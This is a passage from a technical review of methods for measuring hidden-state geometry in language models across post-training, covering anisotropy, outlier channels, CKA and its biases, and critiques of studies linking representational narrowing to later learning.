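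A coordinate that is large but constant raises every cosine by about the same amount, so differences between pairs still reflect the other coordinates. But rogue dimensions often vary a lot as well. Deleting one coordinate from XLNet's last layer left cosines that explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the original ones, so which tokens counted as similar had depended almost entirely on that coordinate. Subtracting the mean does not always remove this dependence. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, it lowered the average cosine, but one to three coordinates still accounted for most of the differences between pairs.

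Standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Cosines between words then agreed better with human judgements of similarity in nearly every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. But standardization is a poor correction for detecting collapse, because it gives every coordinate a variance of 1. If a post-training stage multiplied the variance of one coordinate by 100, the standardized hidden states would not change.

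Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the model's predictions depend on these coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine in the final layer changed the probabilities very little. In BERT, the mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine and its influence on predictions was smaller. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a change in average cosine between checkpoints may reflect a change in how the model handles punctuation.

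### Does anisotropy harm a model?

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes the degeneration of text generated by language models to anisotropic token representations. It combines a training method that makes the representations more isotropic with a new way of choosing each next token, and reports large improvements on three benchmarks in two languages. An improvement from both changes together does not show how much of the degeneration anisotropy caused.

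Mu and Viswanath have more direct evidence, because they changed only the vectors. Removing the mean and the top directions improved the agreement between word vectors and human similarity judgements by 2.3 per cent on average, and improved text classification in 34 of 40 comparisons. But each word had one fixed vector, regardless of context.

The results for language models are less favourable to the claim. Kulkarni and colleagues cite Ding and colleagues (2022), who found that restoring isotropy often brought no statistically significant gain, and Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that anisotropy does not harm clustering. This is expected, at least for a shared offset, because adding the same vector to every hidden state changes the cosines but not the distances between hidden states, and a linear classifier can cancel the offset with its constant term. Anisotropy is therefore a bigger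 problem for comparing hidden states by cosine than for later layers that use them, although a large offset can still matter where the model normalizes vectors by their length.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Gao and colleagues attribute anisotropy to the many rare words in natural text. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found it in language models whose training objectives should not directly produce it through rare words, and they attribute it to the architecture. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a suggestion that the widely used AdamW optimizer contributes. If anisotropy comes with the architecture, a high value in one checkpoint is not a sign of damage. A change between two checkpoints of the same model still needs an explanation, because the architecture stayed the same.

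### Outlying channels in post-training

In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (September 2026), Jha, Liao and colleagues argue that anisotropy is useful and that SFT and reinforcement learning affect it differently. They divide the coordinates of the hidden state, which they call channels, into two groups. For each layer, they run a set of calibration texts through the model and take the absolute value of each channel's mean. They then find the median of these values and the median distance from it. Channels whose value exceeds the median by more than six times that distance are called coherence channels, and the rest are called reasoning channels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 4 per cent of the channels are coherence channels.

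Deleting the selected channels in every layer raised the pretrained model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.84 to 3.9 million. Deleting the same number of other channels, chosen at random, raised it only to 31. Restoring each hidden state to its original length after the deletion made little difference. These results need not contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who removed a single coordinate from a late layer of older models. However, the experiment does not fully justify the names of the two groups. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity does not measure coherence directly, and that deleting equal numbers of channels does not remove equal amounts of activation.

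To compare correct and incorrect answers, they generated both kinds for each prompt and found the subspace each kind occupies in each group of channels. The overlap between the two subspaces, measured from 0 to 1, was close to 1 in the coherence channels and lower in the others. They infer that the coherence channels barely distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. This inference has two problems. First, the overlap expected by chance is higher in a smaller group. By their formula, two unrelated 32-dimensional subspaces have an expected squared overlap of 0.5 in a group of 64 channels and only 0.02 in a group of 1,472. The study's groups have roughly these proportions. Second, two sets of points can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the same line as (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), but a classifier could tell the two pairs apart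 perfectly.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the group-based form of RLVR described earlier. When SFT and GRPO started from the same pretrained model, SFT changed which channels met the selection rule more than GRPO did. In a separate GRPO run that started from an SFT checkpoint, the reasoning channels changed more than the coherence channels, relative to their starting size. Measuring change relative to starting size makes this result more likely, because coherence channels start out large. A change of length 5 is 5 per cent of a starting length of 100, but 25 per cent of a starting length of 20.

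Jha and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so its update depends on how reward varies with the features of an answer. If a change to the weights would alter the length-normalized log-probability of every answer in the group equally, the reward contributes nothing to the update in that direction. SFT doesn't subtract an average, and it raises the probability of everything in the example, including ordinary grammar and phrasing. They note that the argument is only suggestive, since answers can share activations and still respond differently to a change in the weights.

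In their most useful test, they froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used GRPO to learn only one multiplier per channel in each layer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 64.5 to 70.0 per cent with multipliers on all channels and to 69.4 with multipliers on the reasoning channels alone. With multipliers on the coherence channels alone, it reached only 65.1, compared with 67.5 for an equal number of reasoning channels. So training the outlying channels did little to improve this model's mathematical reasoning.

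If the pattern holds more widely, average cosine is a poor way to compare an SFT stage with a reinforcement-learning stage. The selection rule picks the channels with the largest means, and the mean also determines average cosine when the hidden states have fairly uniform lengths. A reinforcement-learning stage could change most of the other channels and barely affect average cosine, while an SFT stage could shift it noticeably by changing a few of the selected channels.

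## CKA: comparing a checkpoint with an earlier one

Effective rank and anisotropy each describe one checkpoint, so comparing two checkpoints means taking the difference between their values. That difference is zero if the two sets of hidden states have the same overall shape, even if individual tokens have different positions within it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses both checkpoints at once and measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one match those in the other.

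### Definition

Run the same n tokens through both checkpoints, take the hidden states of one layer, and subtract each checkpoint's own mean. This gives two centred matrices with one row per token, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one. The matrix XXᵀ is an n × n table of dot products between every pair of tokens. An entry is large and positive if the two tokens lie far from the mean on the same side, and negative if they lie on opposite sides. YYᵀ is the same table for the later checkpoint. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, is

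CKA = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. The second form gives the same number without building the tables, which would have 10 billion entries for 100,000 tokens.

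Suppose the earlier checkpoint places tokens A and B at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and tokens C and D at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the later checkpoint swaps B and C, CKA between the checkpoints is 0.5. The swap does not change the spectrum, so the effective rank is 2 in both.

The tables can hold similarity measures other than the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried a Gaussian function of the distance between inputs and got similar results in most experiments, although a narrow Gaussian, which emphasizes close neighbours, can give different results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses a narrow Gaussian to measure local structure. Most studies of language models use the linear version, which uses the dot product.

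### Changes that leave CKA at 1

Rotating all the hidden states, reflecting them, or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA at 1. So does adding the same vector to every hidden state, because CKA centres them first. In the example with four tokens, a 90-degree rotation makes the cosine between each token's earlier and later hidden states 0, but the dot products between tokens stay the same. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both CKA and cosine because, if training only rotated the hidden states, CKA would stay near 1 however far the cosine fell.

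Stretching some directions more than others lowers CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. Such stretching does not change older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions along which two sets of vectors are most correlated. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unchanged by every invertible linear map gives all full-rank representations the same score once there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. They also point out that, at least in linear models, gradient descent learns first along directions with high variance, so the variance along a direction affects training.

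"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten small image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The test was to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression, and 15.1 per cent with the best CCA measure. On Transformers, the architecture of language models, all the measures did reasonably well and CKA had no clear advantage.

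CKA ignores rotations, which is appropriate for networks that start from different random weights, because their coordinates have no common meaning. But a later checkpoint of the same model inherits its coordinates from the earlier one, so a rotation is a real change that the following layers must compensate for. Reversing the sign of one coordinate for every token leaves CKA at 1, but a later layer with unchanged weights would receive the opposite signal from that coordinate. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore also include the cosine between each token's old and new hidden states, and the distance the mean hidden state has moved.

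### A measure of change in either direction

CKA gives the same score whichever checkpoint comes first, so it cannot distinguish collapse from expansion. If C and D move to (0, 0) in the later checkpoint while A and B stay in place, the square becomes a line, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1, and CKA is 0.71. In the reverse order, the effective rank rises from 1 to 2, and CKA is still 0.71.

This holds for longer spectra too. When both checkpoints arrange the tokens in the same way along each principal direction and only the variances differ, CKA equals the cosine between the two lists of eigenvalues. In the earlier example of falling effective rank, where the eigenvalues change from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 8.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, CKA is 0.79, and it is the same for the reverse change.

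A low score can therefore reflect useful specialization, damage or an expansion into new directions. It can also occur without any change in the outputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared models trained on clean data with models trained on data containing wrong labels, typing errors or bad grammar. The hidden states differed even on test examples where the two models made the same prediction, though usually less than on examples where they disagreed.

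### Why the largest directions dominate

CKA can also miss a collapse altogether. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ of XXᵀ and μⱼ of YYᵀ, which are the variances along the principal directions multiplied by n − 1:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here uᵢ contains the tokens' positions along the earlier checkpoint's i-th direction, scaled to length 1, and vⱼ contains their positions along the later checkpoint's j-th direction, scaled the same way. Each squared dot product measures how closely the two sets of positions match, and its weight is the product of the two directions' variances. A match between two directions that each have 1 per cent of the variance therefore counts 1/2,500 as much as an equally close match between two that each have 50 per cent.

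Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, work out what happens when random noise of equal variance replaces the hidden states' positions along one direction, k. They compare CKA with the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a related score that adds up singular values where CKA adds up their squares:

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

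NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

When a direction is replaced with noise, the fall in CKA depends on the square of that direction's variance, and the fall in NBS depends on the variance itself. For eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, replacing the lowest-variance direction lowers CKA to 0.97 and NBS to 0.90, while replacing the highest-variance direction lowers them to 0.47 and 0.60. For eigenvalues 8.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, replacing all three low-variance directions lowers CKA only to 0.99 but NBS to 0.85.

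The effect is more extreme with a long tail, as in the earlier example with 90 per cent of the variance along one direction and the rest spread over a hundred others. If 99 of those hundred directions lose all their variance, the effective rank falls from 2.19 to 1.01, which is almost complete collapse, but CKA between the two checkpoints is 0.9999 and NBS is 0.95. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found CKA values above 0.98 in most layers of a 32-billion-parameter model after SFT. Such high values do not rule out large changes along low-variance directions.

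The first token's vector, which is often very long in middle layers, can dominate in the same way. Its dot product with itself far outweighs the rest of the table combined, so CKA would stay close to 1 as long as that vector kept its length relative to the other tokens' vectors, however else those changed.

CKA also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. The score is flat near its maximum of 1, so halving a small change reduces the fall in CKA to about a quarter. In the square example, moving C and D 10 per cent closer to the centre lowers CKA by 0.0055, and moving them 5 per cent closer lowers it by 0.0013. A score of 0.99 may therefore reflect a change only about three times as large as a score of 0.999 does.

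### Tests against behaviour

This insensitivity matters if the model uses the directions that CKA neglects. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of one layer's hidden states, starting with the smallest, and measured how much accuracy a linear probe lost when trained on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable by a similarity measure once the measure showed a larger difference between the original and reduced hidden states than between BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

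In the last layer, CKA did not detect a difference until 97 per cent of the components were gone, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50 per cent).

Ding and colleagues put two other measures through the same test. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain. When the two sets differ only in their variance along each direction, this total is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values, so low-variance directions have more influence than in CKA. The Procrustes distance detected the deletion once about 85 per cent of components had been removed, when accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlated directions that account for more of the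 original vectors, detected it at about 55 per cent, when accuracy was still 75 per cent.

PWCCA is sensitive, but it also picks up differences that do not matter, which a good measure should ignore. Two BERT models with different random starts behave much alike on ordinary text, yet PWCCA placed their seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA was more specific, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes made this distinction only for layers four or five apart.

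The 97 per cent figure depends on this baseline. Two models trained from different random weights usually differ far more than consecutive checkpoints do, so CKA might detect a smaller deletion between post-training stages. For that comparison, the natural baseline is the CKA between two runs of the same stage with different random seeds.

Ding and colleagues also made the comparison without a threshold. For each set of models or modified hidden states, they measured how far each member was from the best-performing one, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between that distance and the difference in performance. A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly.

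| What varied among the BERT models | Measure of performance | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on examples that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
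| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA is the best of the three measures when the differences are large, as between layers, and clearly the worst when small components disappear. The third row most resembles post-training, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data. Their accuracy on the difficult examples ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent, and all three measures partly tracked it, even though Ding and colleagues computed them on ordinary text. None of the measures did well on the last two rows.

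Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise until it scored highly against recordings from monkeys' brains, to see what a high score guarantees. In recordings from one brain region, the adjusted data reached a CKA close to 1, but a classifier still identified which feature the animal was attending to less accurately than it did from the real recordings. In the one dataset where they checked, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. The score needed before most such information appeared ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, and also varied between datasets. There is therefore no general value above which two checkpoints count as equivalent. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) similarly argues that CKA's numerical values carry no intuitive meaning.

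### Few samples and many dimensions

Small samples push CKA upward. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices, whose true score is 0. If both have n rows and d columns, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

With 4,096 dimensions, two sets of pure noise score 0.89 with 500 tokens, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

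As with the participation ratio, the bias comes from pairing each token with itself, here on the diagonal of each table. Those entries are always positive, so they raise the score even if the two checkpoints share nothing. In the example where B and C swapped places, the two tables have no non-zero entries in common off the diagonal, so the whole score of 0.5 comes from the diagonal. The four tokens can form two opposite pairs in three ways, which score 1, 0.5 and 0.5 against the original, so shuffling the tokens at random gives 0.67 on average. A debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper, gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0, as they should. The debiased score ranges from −1 to 1.

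Real hidden states are not spread evenly over all their dimensions, which makes the bias smaller. If the two checkpoints have the same participation ratio (PR) and hidden states of similar length, then roughly

uncorrected CKA ≈ (true CKA + PR/n) / (1 + PR/n)

For a true CKA of 0.6 and a participation ratio of 500, the uncorrected score is about 0.8 with 500 tokens and 0.62 with 10,000. This bias makes a changed checkpoint look more similar to the earlier one than it is. The bias also varies between layers with different participation ratios, so it may explain part of an apparent pattern across layers.

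Murphy and colleagues recommend a shuffled control, which means scrambling the rows of one matrix so that they no longer match the other's. When they did this to brain recordings and compared them with image networks, the uncorrected score hardly changed, and for one type of recording it did not change at all. The debiased score fell to zero. Running the control on checkpoints also takes little compute. The correction matters most for anyone who computes CKA in small batches to save memory, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposes, because each batch is a small sample.

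### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Even with plenty of data, a few inputs can dominate CKA. Suppose that hidden states have a length of about 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions, and that a stage moves 1 per cent of the tokens by the same vector, of length 10. CKA falls from 1 to about 0.1, although the other 99 per cent have not moved. The model's outputs may stay the same if later layers don't use the direction of the shift. In post-training, the tokens that mark the start and end of a chat turn could plausibly shift this way, since the base model may rarely have seen them.

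Davari and colleagues (2022) studied shifts of this kind. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could also alter several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while leaving the network's function almost unchanged. This shows that CKA can change with almost no change in function, but not how often that happens in ordinary training, which does not aim at a particular CKA score.

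The opposite error, in which CKA changes little although the network's function changes a lot, has occurred in ordinary sequential training. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied image models that learn to label new kinds of object in successive rounds. It compared CKA with a stitching test, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. For two training methods designed to limit forgetting, CKA showed only minor changes in the layers that produce the labels, while the stitching test showed a severe loss of performance.

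### Evidence from system prompts

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides the best evidence that CKA can track behaviour in modern language models. A system prompt is the text placed before a conversation to set a model's role or rules. Usama and Chang gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 questions under each of 20 system prompts and again with no system prompt. For each layer, they calculated CKA between the hidden states with and without the prompt. They defined penetration as the share of layers with an average CKA below 0.95. Penetration ranged from 3.6 per cent in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 68.8 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model.

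They then measured how much each model's answers varied across system prompts, using the overlap in wording between answers. Across the 17 models, the Spearman correlation between penetration and this variation was 0.761. Some prompts demanded a particular format, which in itself changes the wording, but the correlation was still 0.645 without those prompts. The models ranked in nearly the same order at any threshold from 0.90 to 0.99. Procrustes distance also agreed with CKA (a correlation of 0.99), so CKA's neglect of small directions made little difference to the overall results here.

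They also tested whether the affected layers mattered. While a model answered coding questions under a system prompt, they took the five layers with the lowest CKA and replaced their hidden states with those from the run without the prompt. They then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers' states changed the amount of code in the answers more. This supports a link between CKA and behaviour, but part of the difference is expected, since replacing a hidden state with a nearly identical one has little effect.

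The correlation also rests on fewer than 17 independent cases, because each model supplies one data point and six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. It shows that models whose hidden states change more also vary their wording more, but it doesn't show that CKA can predict whether a particular answer will change. Usama and Chang also apply the uncorrected formula to the tokens of one question at a time, where the bias is likely to be largest.

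Their conclusions about safety are less well supported. Prompts telling the model to refuse harmful requests had a penetration of only 7.3 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for prompts assigning a persona, and Usama and Chang infer that models represent safety instructions without acting on them deeply. But the test used general questions about facts, reasoning and writing, which would rarely call for a refusal. A linear classifier could also identify the type of prompt from the change in hidden states with at least 85 per cent accuracy at every layer, including those where CKA was close to 1, so the change contained information about the prompt that CKA hardly reflects.

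Restrictive prompts and a prompt telling the model it had no restrictions also produced almost the same CKA profile across layers (correlation 0.997). Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of instruction use the same computational pathway. CKA does not support this, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction, so two opposite changes to the hidden states can have the same score.

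These results concern prompts, which do not change the weights, so the later layers process the altered hidden states as they would any others. A post-training stage can also change the later layers, which may then cancel a large change in the hidden states or amplify a small one. The correlation of 0.761 therefore cannot be applied to checkpoint comparisons without a similar study of models before and after training.

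## Measurements through a chain of fine-tuning stages

In a May 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues measured effective rank, anisotropy and CKA across whole chains of post-training stages and tested how well each checkpoint then learned something new. They claim that successive stages can narrow a model's hidden states, and that this narrowing predicts worse learning later. Their reported results fit this claim very closely, but they also fit, almost as closely, the simpler idea that a model learns new tasks less well the longer it has trained.

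### Design

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used LoRA with rank 16 and four sequences of stages, which included general SFT, mathematics, code, preference optimization, refusals and long reasoning traces. After each stage, they ran the 12,000 reference texts through the checkpoint and measured its hidden states.

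They then trained each checkpoint on a task that had not appeared in any stage, using the same budget for each, and recorded its performance as the future-task score. They took the geometric measurements before this training, so the new task could not influence them.

As controls, Liu and colleagues swap the order of mathematics and code, vary the LoRA rank, and compare each specialized stage with general SFT on the same number of tokens. They also fully fine-tune one 1-billion-parameter model to check whether LoRA itself causes the narrowing, and they repeat the core runs at that size with three random seeds.

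### One sequence in detail

The most complete results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each row of the table is a checkpoint, and each stage starts from the one above.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank / d | Anisotropy | CKA to base | Logit entropy | LoRA overlap | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 4.34 | – | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
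| Mathematics SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 3.88 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.74 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
| General refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

Logit entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens, so a lower value means more confident predictions. LoRA overlap measures how much a stage's update reuses the directions of earlier updates. The table lists an overlap of 0.24 for general SFT, which is odd because no earlier update exists at that point.

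The hidden states become more concentrated by every measure at each of the four SFT stages, whereas Li and colleagues describe SFT as expanding them. The change is modest for a collapse, as the effective rank falls from about 1,137 to about 891 in a model with 1,536 dimensions.

Safety SFT does the most damage to later learning, accounting for 4.2 of the 10.3 points lost. It also produces the largest fall in logit entropy. But it lowers effective rank by 0.05, the same amount as mathematics SFT, which accounts for only 2.6 points.

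The refresh, a short extra round of training on general data, recovers 0.06 of the 0.16 lost in effective rank and 4.5 of the 10.3 points lost on the future task. On every measure, the model ends up close to where it was after code SFT, before the safety stage.

A second set of results compares types of training data across four of the models, using a combined collapse index in which higher values mean more concentrated representations. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the index and future-task score are 0.34 and 67.1 for code, 0.39 and 66.4 for mathematics, 0.45 and 64.7 for long reasoning traces, and 0.50 and 63.1 for safety. The four types of data rank in the same order on both measures for the other three models.

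The sixteen data points support the claim about as strongly as four would, because the same ranking of data types repeats in each model. Something else about safety data could explain both the higher index and the lower score. For example, training on refusals may be worse preparation for the future task than training on code. The drop in score for a given rise in the index also varies between models. From code to safety, TinyLlama's index rises by 0.17 and its score falls by 4.1 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's index rises by 0.13 and its score falls by 5.4 points.

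### The linear argument

Liu and colleagues turn the rough mechanism outlined earlier into a short derivation. Let C be the centred hidden states before a stage, with one row per token, and let G be the centred changes that the stage makes to them. The covariance matrix afterwards is

Σ_new = Σ_old + (CᵀG + GᵀC + GᵀG) / (n − 1)

The GᵀG term can only add variance. If successive stages move the hidden states along the same few directions, the term adds variance along those directions each time. The derivation assumes this alignment, but a rank-16 update to each weight matrix does not guarantee it, because the updates act in many layers and their effects depend on the input.

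Suppose a future task depends on a direction with variance s, and a linear classifier has to learn it from noisy examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/s, so if s falls from 1 to 0.25, the task needs about four times as many. Liu and colleagues predict from this that narrowing should do the most harm to tasks that rely on low-variance directions. Testing this prediction requires several future tasks that rely on different directions, so one future-task score per checkpoint isn't enough.

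The second step does not quite follow from the first, because the first explains how the large directions grow, while the second requires the small ones to shrink. In the earlier example where only the largest eigenvalue grew, from 4 to 34, the effective rank halved, but the smallest direction kept its variance of 1. By the 1/s rule, a task that depends on that direction would need no more examples than before. Only the mixed terms, CᵀG and GᵀC, could reduce that variance, and the argument includes no reason to expect that they would.

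Gradient descent provides a better link, which Liu and colleagues mention but do not develop. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, each step multiplies the error along a direction with variance λ by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if η exceeds 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance. The number of steps needed to learn a direction therefore grows with λ₁/λ. For the smallest direction in the example, this ratio rises from 4 to 34, so learning it takes about 8.5 times as many steps. That would lower a score measured after a fixed number of steps, even though no direction had lost variance. Optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight, may remove some of this slowdown.

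### Remedies

Liu and colleagues try four ways of preserving the ability to learn. Replay mixes examples from other domains into each stage, so that the updates do not all push in the same directions. A refresh puts the general data in a short round of its own. The diversity penalty is the squared-cosine term described earlier. The last remedy, decorrelation, penalizes a LoRA update for using the same directions as earlier updates:

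penalty = ‖QₜᵀQ₍<ₜ₎‖²

Here the columns of Qₜ span the directions of the current update and those of Q₍<ₜ₎ span the directions of all earlier ones. The penalty is zero if the two sets are at right angles.

Each remedy has a drawback. Replay leaves less of the training for the target skill. A strong diversity penalty can prevent useful specialization, and decorrelation can force an update into directions less helpful for the task. Liu and colleagues therefore count a remedy as successful only if it reduces concentration while keeping most of the gain on the target skill, so a penalty that raises effective rank but ruins the model's mathematics would fail.

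The remedies are useful as evidence as well as in practice, because they change the geometry deliberately. The diversity penalty may be the most informative because it needs no extra data. If it raised both effective rank and the future-task score, general retraining could not be the explanation. The refresh, the only remedy in the detailed sequence, can't rule out that explanation.

### Narrowing or more training?

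Over the five checkpoints before the refresh, effective rank has a correlation of 0.993 with the future-task score. But a score that falls steadily will correlate strongly with any quantity that changes steadily from stage to stage, including the stage number (0 for the base model, 1 for general SFT and so on).

| Predictor | Correlation with future-task score, before the refresh | Correlation including the refresh |
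|---|---|---|
| Stage number | −0.985 | −0.84 |
| Effective rank | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Anisotropy | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| CKA to base | 0.989 | 0.974 |
| Logit entropy | 0.996 | 0.995 |

With five points, the difference between 0.985 and 0.993 means nothing. Effective rank and stage number also correlate at −0.996, so no regression on these rows could separate their effects.

One way to remove the shared trend is to correlate the changes at each stage instead of the levels. The four falls in effective rank are 0.03, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.05, and the corresponding falls in score are 1.6, 2.6, 1.9 and 4.2. Their correlation of 0.82 is in the expected direction, but with only four pairs it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

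Independent evidence suggests that the amount of training may matter. Liu and colleagues report that concentration grows with the number of tokens in a stage. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a loss of plasticity in small language models even when the mixture of languages they trained on stayed the same. The decline may therefore not require a chain of different objectives.

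The refresh is the only row that doesn't fit the pattern. A straight line through the earlier rows predicts a score of about 59 for this fifth stage, but the actual score is 65.2. More training can evidently help if the data are right. However, the refresh both raises effective rank and trains the model again on general data, which may restore skills that the future task uses. The higher score could come from either. Even if the cause is geometric, anisotropy and logit entropy fit the six rows as well as effective rank does, so the table gives no reason to single out the number of directions in use as the cause.

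A useful control would be a model trained only on general data for as many tokens as the four stages combined. If its future-task score fell to about 61 while its effective rank stayed high, narrowing would not be the cause of the drop. If both stayed high, that would rule out the amount of training. Liu and colleagues specify a comparison with general SFT of equal length for each stage, but the results for the detailed sequence don't include it.

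### Branches from one checkpoint

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, held the amount of training fixed. The study measures damage to the current model rather than later learning, and it does not replicate the four-stage chain. Wang fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B on general instructions for 300 steps, then made four copies of the checkpoint and trained each for another 600 steps. One copy continued as before, another used a learning rate 15 times as high, a third trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and the fourth trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at eight times the original learning rate. Wang repeated the experiment with three random seeds and measured every checkpoint on the same held-out general texts.

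The branches have the same starting point and length, so stage number cannot explain the differences between them. Effective rank, computed from the singular values of centred hidden states, began at about 813 out of a possible 1,024. It fell by 5 to 16 with the high learning rate. It rose by 65 to 74 with eight repeated examples, although this branch had the worst loss on the held-out texts. In a separate set of runs, effective rank computed from eigenvalues rose even more under repetition, ending at 329 compared with 175 in normal training.

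Anyone who treated falling rank as the sign of trouble would have judged the most damaged model to be the healthiest. Wang attributes the rise in rank to variance moving from the largest direction to the smaller ones, but does not know why overfitting causes this.

The mathematics branch most resembles a stage in the chain. It learned the mathematics and got somewhat worse on general text, and its effective rank rose slightly, by 3 to 4. In the chain, mathematics SFT lowered normalized effective rank from 0.71 to 0.66. Mathematical training therefore doesn't always lower the effective rank of the hidden states, though the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies differ in model, training method and formula.

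Wang also tested whether geometric measures could give early warning of damage. An alarm that combined five measures and responded to changes in either direction went off within 60 steps in all nine damaged runs. But the loss on held-out text had usually crossed its own threshold by then, and the alarm came first in only one run, by 10 steps. The alarm also went off in all three healthy runs. In this one small model, held-out loss detected damage faster and more reliably than the geometric measures, although the direction of their change did help to identify the kind of damage.

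### Are the values plausible?

The base model's effective rank of 0.74 is surprisingly high by the eigenvalue formula that Liu and colleagues give. Even if all the other directions had equal variance, the largest could account for at most about 8 per cent of the total variance.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of up to about 8,000 in this model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also found that in models with such large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. If a single direction has half the variance, the normalized effective rank cannot exceed about 0.05.

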